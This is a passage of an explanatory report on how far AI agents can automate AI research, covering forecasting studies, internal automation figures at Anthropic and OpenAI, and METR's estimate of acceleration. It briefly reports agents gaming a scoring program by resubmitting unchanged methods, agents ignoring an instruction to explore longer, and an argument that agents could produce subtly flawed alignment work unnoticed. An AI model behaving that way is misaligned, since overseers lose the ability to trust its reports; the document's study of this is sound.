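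A follow-up study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small models trained on past results predicted research success as well as leading models or better. It covered only research on language and did not test whether the predictions led to better choices of projects.

### Predicting the size of an improvement

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, studied decisions closer to those an automated researcher would face. They gathered 2,653 experiments from nine set-ups, where each experiment changed a standard way of training or running a model. They gave Claude Opus 5 descriptions of the changes without the results and asked it to predict how much each change would help.

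The next table gives the rank correlation between Opus 5's predictions and the measured results in five of the set-ups. The correlation is 1 if the model puts the changes in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. The costs are averages.

| Set-up | GPU-hours per experiment | Past results supplied | Correlation without them | Correlation with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
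| Running a model faster | 16 | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Pre-training a small model | 18 | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Teaching mathematics from another model's answers | 37 | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Pre-training a small diffusion model | 72 | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| RL on code | 407 | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Opus 5 had useful knowledge before it saw any results, and its predictions improved in every set-up when the researchers put past results in its context window. In the small pre-training set-up, past results helped much more than extra reasoning. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at low effort increased it to 0.89.

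Better predictions also led to better choices. When Opus 5 had to pick three of 16 experiments, giving it past results shrank the gap between the improvement from its best pick and that from the best of the 16 by an average of 58%. In a longer test, where it could run up to 24 experiments, past results raised the best improvement it found by 15.8%. This contradicts LeCun's description of language-model agents, because the model predicted the effects of possible actions and used those predictions to choose among them.

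One example suggests that Opus 5 does more than look up similar cases. Karpathy's nanochat already uses Muon, an efficient procedure for adjusting weights. A statistical method that relied on similar experiments elsewhere predicted that a variant of Muon would lower nanochat's prediction error by 0.018. Opus 5, given no past results, predicted that the variant would raise the error by 0.035, and the actual increase was 0.036.

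These experiments were all much smaller than a leading company's main training run. The pre-trained models had 100 to 190 million weights, and the average experiment took 65 GPU-hours, or $130 at an assumed $2 an hour. A $5 million run would cost nearly 40,000 times as much. Predictions were weakest for RL on code, where experiments cost the most and the model had the fewest past results. Other differences between the tasks may have contributed, but expensive experiments will usually leave fewer records to learn from. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so good predictions about small models may be wrong about large ones.

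### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also make good predictions from rules that fail in new situations. Researchers have debated for years whether a network that learns to predict sequences also forms a model of what produces them.

The best-known early evidence came from the board game Othello. In 2022, researchers trained a network on lists of legal moves without showing it a board, and found that they could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler readout worked if it classified pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move or the opponent, instead of by color. These results suggested that the network had learned to track the board by predicting moves.

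But a network may contain information that it doesn't use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave networks small sets of examples from many new tasks that depended only on the state of an Othello board, and examined how they generalized. If two series of moves lead to the same board, a network that relies on a model of the board should treat them alike in any such task. The networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even when the boards were different.

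Their main experiment used planets. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. Newton's law of gravity explains these paths with a single formula for the force between two bodies:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*².

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers then gave the transformer a few examples of the force on a planet and asked it to predict the rest, which it did poorly. The formulas that best fit its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the data it was given. The network had learned something like the astronomer Kepler's geometric patterns, which describe orbits well, without Newton's explanation for them. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), notes that the failure occurred even with 20 billion tokens of training data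 and that its cause was unclear.

There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to automated researchers. First, the transformer was trained only on coordinates, while a language model's training data includes Newton's law and many explanations of it. Second, the transformer could not intervene, while a research agent can change one part of a training method, keep everything else the same and observe the result. This is a much better way to discover causes than observing planets.

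Human AI researchers also lack a theory that explains training runs the way Newton's law explains orbits. Their scaling laws describe patterns in past results, much as Kepler's laws describe patterns in orbits. Wen's experts did no better than chance. People have still made rapid progress in AI, so an automated researcher might not need a deeper understanding than they have.

Vafa's result is a stronger warning about the search for a new paradigm. Agents may become very good at improving transformers but still be poor judges of what should replace them. Rules that work for changes to familiar methods may fail for a learning algorithm unlike any in the records, just as the transformer's rules failed when the task changed from predicting position to predicting force. Wang and colleagues tested some changes to architectures and training objectives, but each was a variation on an existing method.

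### The parts of AI progress that aren't digital

AI progress also depends on chips and electricity. Factories and power stations take years to build, and better predictions of training runs won't speed up their construction. But an agent can do research without building them, using the computers a company already has. A shortage of computers limits the number and size of its experiments, and therefore which ideas it can discover.

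The need to collect data about people can limit AI research. To find out whether an AI tutor helps students remember algebra a month later, someone has to wait a month and test the students. Using more agents doesn't shorten the wait. Agents could experiment on simulated students, but they would still need real ones to check the simulation. A better model of how people behave would help with this, but a better model of how objects move would not.

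LeCun's argument applies most directly to robotics research, where experiments involve the physical world. Researchers can run many of these experiments in simulation, but they eventually have to test real robots. An AI company could leave robotics for later and start by automating research on coding, mathematics and training methods. That would not automate every kind of AI research, but it might speed up AI progress considerably.

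### What would show that a world model is missing

A team could test whether poor prediction is holding automated research back by having agents propose several hundred changes to a training method, running all of them at a modest scale, and keeping the results secret. It would then give the same small budget to three selectors: the agent, a group of experienced researchers, and an ideal selector that already knew the results, like one that Wang and colleagues used for comparison.

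If the ideal selector found far better methods than the agent did, poor prediction would be limiting the research. If the human researchers came close to the ideal selector, people would have a useful model of training runs that the agent lacked. But if even the ideal selector found little of value among the proposals, the agent's main problem would be its ideas, and a better world model would help only if it improved its proposals. The team should include some methods unlike any in the agent's records and repeat a few tests in much larger models, because rules learned from past experiments are most likely to fail in those cases.

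Even if language models clearly failed to predict the results of AI experiments, that would not show that LeCun has the right remedy. To show that, a JEPA trained on records of past experiments would have to predict new ones better than a language model trained on the same records. To test his emphasis on the physical world, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on text alone and the other on text plus a large amount of video and robot data, and compare their predictions of AI experiments. If the extra data made no difference, a weak grasp of the physical world would probably not be what holds back automated AI research.

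## What AI systems have done in AI research without these capabilities

AI companies already use models with frozen weights for much of their research. If those models do a piece of research well, that piece does not require stronger continual learning or human-like sample efficiency. Failures are harder to interpret, because the model could lack one of these abilities, be poorly set up or have a weakness that the next model will not have.

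### Tasks with a clear score

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what the code does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

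The figure of 52 depends heavily on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Code that a company has already spent months improving can be sped up much less. But every model started from the same code, so comparing the models with each other and with people still shows that, on a task with quick feedback and a fixed goal, models can go from slightly worse than a skilled person to far better within a year, without a new way of learning on the job.

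Anthropic has also given agents an open problem in AI safety: using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method was scored by the share it closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

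*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tried this kind of search on ten alignment failures, which are ways models behave contrary to what people want, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their false beliefs. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and send the model to a separate program for scoring.

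For each test, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest tests.

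The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents did have a form of memory. Each attempt began in a fresh session, but the agent could read a file of what it had already tried, and all five agents posted their results to a shared forum. When the team removed the forum from a run on sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs), the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The team ran each condition only once, so the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, written records provided some of the benefit that critics expect from continual learning.

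### Why the human comparison is indirect

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods, and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The participants' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The team does not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could do so for two days. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the method is. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high on average. The people in the study also may not have been the strongest researchers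 in the field.

A second comparison is more relevant to research taste. The team started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's sense of direction added nothing measurable in this setting, probably because testing a bad idea took only half an hour on one GPU. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each test would take much longer. They suggest training models to forecast which experiments will succeed, which amounts to giving the agents better taste.

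In an early test of AI improving its successor, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

These results all depend on a trustworthy score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no such score, and that agents could produce convincing work on them containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Even with a score, agents cheated on 2.4% of the 1,601 methods in the study, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance.

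### Choosing the next step in a project

Most research decisions are smaller than choosing a problem but can't be scored immediately. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

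The test favours the models, because it uses only moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% and 20%, a model would match the researcher overall only if about two thirds of all decisions were of the first kind:

0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50.

Researchers presumably do better than that. Still, the models are improving at a small-scale version of research taste, although a Claude model was the judge.

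### Two whole projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on entire research projects with no score to improve. They took research questions from two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differs from what it has learned to expect. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model use and a separate GPU budget. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

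The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote two complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for was impossible, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap".

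| What went wrong | What happened | Most likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up ideas too early | Small tests on poorly chosen data | Research taste |
| Failing to change course | Agents answered bad reviews by adding caveats | Research taste, or a person telling the agent to start again |
| Misjudging time and money | Both agents left over half the model budget unspent | Experience of earlier projects, in notes or weights |
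| Losing track of instructions | Both papers broke the page limit | Better management of the context window |
| Unclear writing | Reviewers could not tell what mattered | Practice with feedback from expert readers |

Continual learning might have helped with the budgets. An agent that remembered several projects would know that it can edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours and that it tends to finish early.

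It is less clear that memory would have fixed the main failure, which was that the agents committed themselves too soon. They had done the same in pilot runs, so Kirgis and colleagues added an instruction to spend a minimum time exploring. This gave the agents the most important lesson from the earlier runs in writing, but they acknowledged the instruction and later ignored it. Training the lesson into the weights might have worked better, but nobody tried this.

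A software bug forced the agent to restart with a short summary 14 times on the data question and five times on the personas question, which made the two runs an accidental test of memory within a project. The data paper scored lower, but Kirgis and colleagues saw the same failures in both runs and do not think the restarts made a meaningful difference.

The agents also had access to feedback from several AI reviewers. The one built into their software never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews as a reward in RL, which would extend current training methods and require no new paradigm. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

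The results from these two projects may not generalize. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The original researchers had spent months on their questions, and nobody measured what a person could do in six days. A repeat of the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced similar failures, except that this agent spent its model budget in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since, including GPT-6 Astra.

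### Work inside AI companies

A company can use agents that would fail at a whole project, because its staff can choose the question and notice when an approach has stopped working. According to Anthropic's automation index, Claude led 26% of AI research and development under supervision in August 2026. Mint reports that this work and level 3 work, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, together made up more than 90% of the total.

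The share of work Claude leads was only 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These self-reported ratings do not show how much human work AI has replaced. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for projects nobody would otherwise have done, and some of the work Claude leads may be of this kind. About 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

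OpenAI's "research intern" likewise does well-defined tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August. But over the previous six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI produced these figures itself and used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded.

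Some of this work seemed to need knowledge that people acquire on the job. OpenAI's staff say that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Fewer researchers now ask for help in one of the main support channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging option was responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two to three days. Given Patel's argument about unwritten knowledge, one would expect agents to struggle with such problems. They may do well because they can search the company's records and test each explanation quickly.

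The companies themselves report that models without strong continual learning assist with nearly all kinds of AI research and lead a sizable minority of it under supervision. These models do not yet carry out the whole research cycle without direction.

### How much faster research has become

Faster work on many tasks need not mean that AI itself improves much faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent said that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A month earlier, Amodei had estimated that coding models made overall progress only 15% to 20% faster. The two figures can both be right if the faster work accounts for only about 22% of what determines the pace of progress:

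1 / (0.78 + 0.22/4) ≈ 1.2.

The rest could consist of waiting for experiments to finish, choosing between ideas and checking results. Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

By August, Anthropic thought the gain was larger. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its Risk Report that its research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast.

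METR's November report on Anthropic is the closest thing to an outside check. It found that progress on the company's internal index had become 1.9 times as fast. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which is 0.72 of the extra 0.9. If so, progress without AI's help would have been 1.18 times as fast as before, and AI made it about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). This is well above Amodei's February estimate but below a doubling.

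Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check it, and METR needs the company's cooperation to get access. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. The index is also based on well-specified tests, the kind of task AI does best.

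Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who changed their forecasts in response to the report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their progress. But a report with its main evidence removed can do little to resolve the doubts of readers who distrusted those descriptions.

Naam had reached a much more sceptical conclusion in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures imply only about 1.7 times. According to Noahpinion's summary of the argument, agents in OpenAI's data automate only short pieces of research, each improvement in AI adds less speed than the last, and there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated.

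METR's report challenges the last of these points, at least for one company. Even where progress is steady, AI may be contributing a lot, because if improvements are becoming harder to find, as the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue, progress might have slowed without AI's help. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data is needed. His argument is mainly about whether progress will run away, and AI could still automate a large share of research even if the feedback loop is too weak for that.

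### Whether the failures match the critics' predictions

Sutskever's complaint that AI systems get high scores but do ordinary work poorly fits the record best. Claude is far better than a skilled person at speeding up a small training program, but it could not produce an acceptable paper when given a question that had no score attached. Some of this gap may be temporary. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff give Claude, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, another Claude model judged whether it had succeeded, and the staff still chose the tasks.

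The evidence on continual learning is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Epoch AI in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could write down lessons from a complex board game but did not improve over 30 attempts. Patel and Byrnes would expect this. But agents have become good at repairing systems unique to one company, and Chen's agents kept improving their methods using only a memory file and a forum.

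Byrnes also doubts that language models can come up with useful new concepts. Chen's agents tended to follow the existing literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. When the team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough, the best ones scored higher for originality than the human proposals. In a broader audit, the novel method did much better than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. So the agents can move away from familiar methods when required to, though none of these variations was close to a new learning paradigm.

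LeCun's diagnosis fits Kirgis's agents less well. They were poor at deciding how much evidence they needed and what to do after a disappointing result. Predicting the outcome of each experiment better might have saved some time, but it would not have made them follow up on the results they already had.

Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether present training methods and architectures can produce the judgement that research needs. It thinks progress is unlikely to stall, but says that if scaling does not produce this judgement, further progress could require replacing the transformer. It also argues that AI could greatly accelerate research without good taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Gundlach and colleagues found that two large changes produced most of the measured gains in training efficiency, which is evidence against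 this argument. If they are right, agents that only scale and repair the current design could greatly increase the amount of research without finding the design that replaces it.
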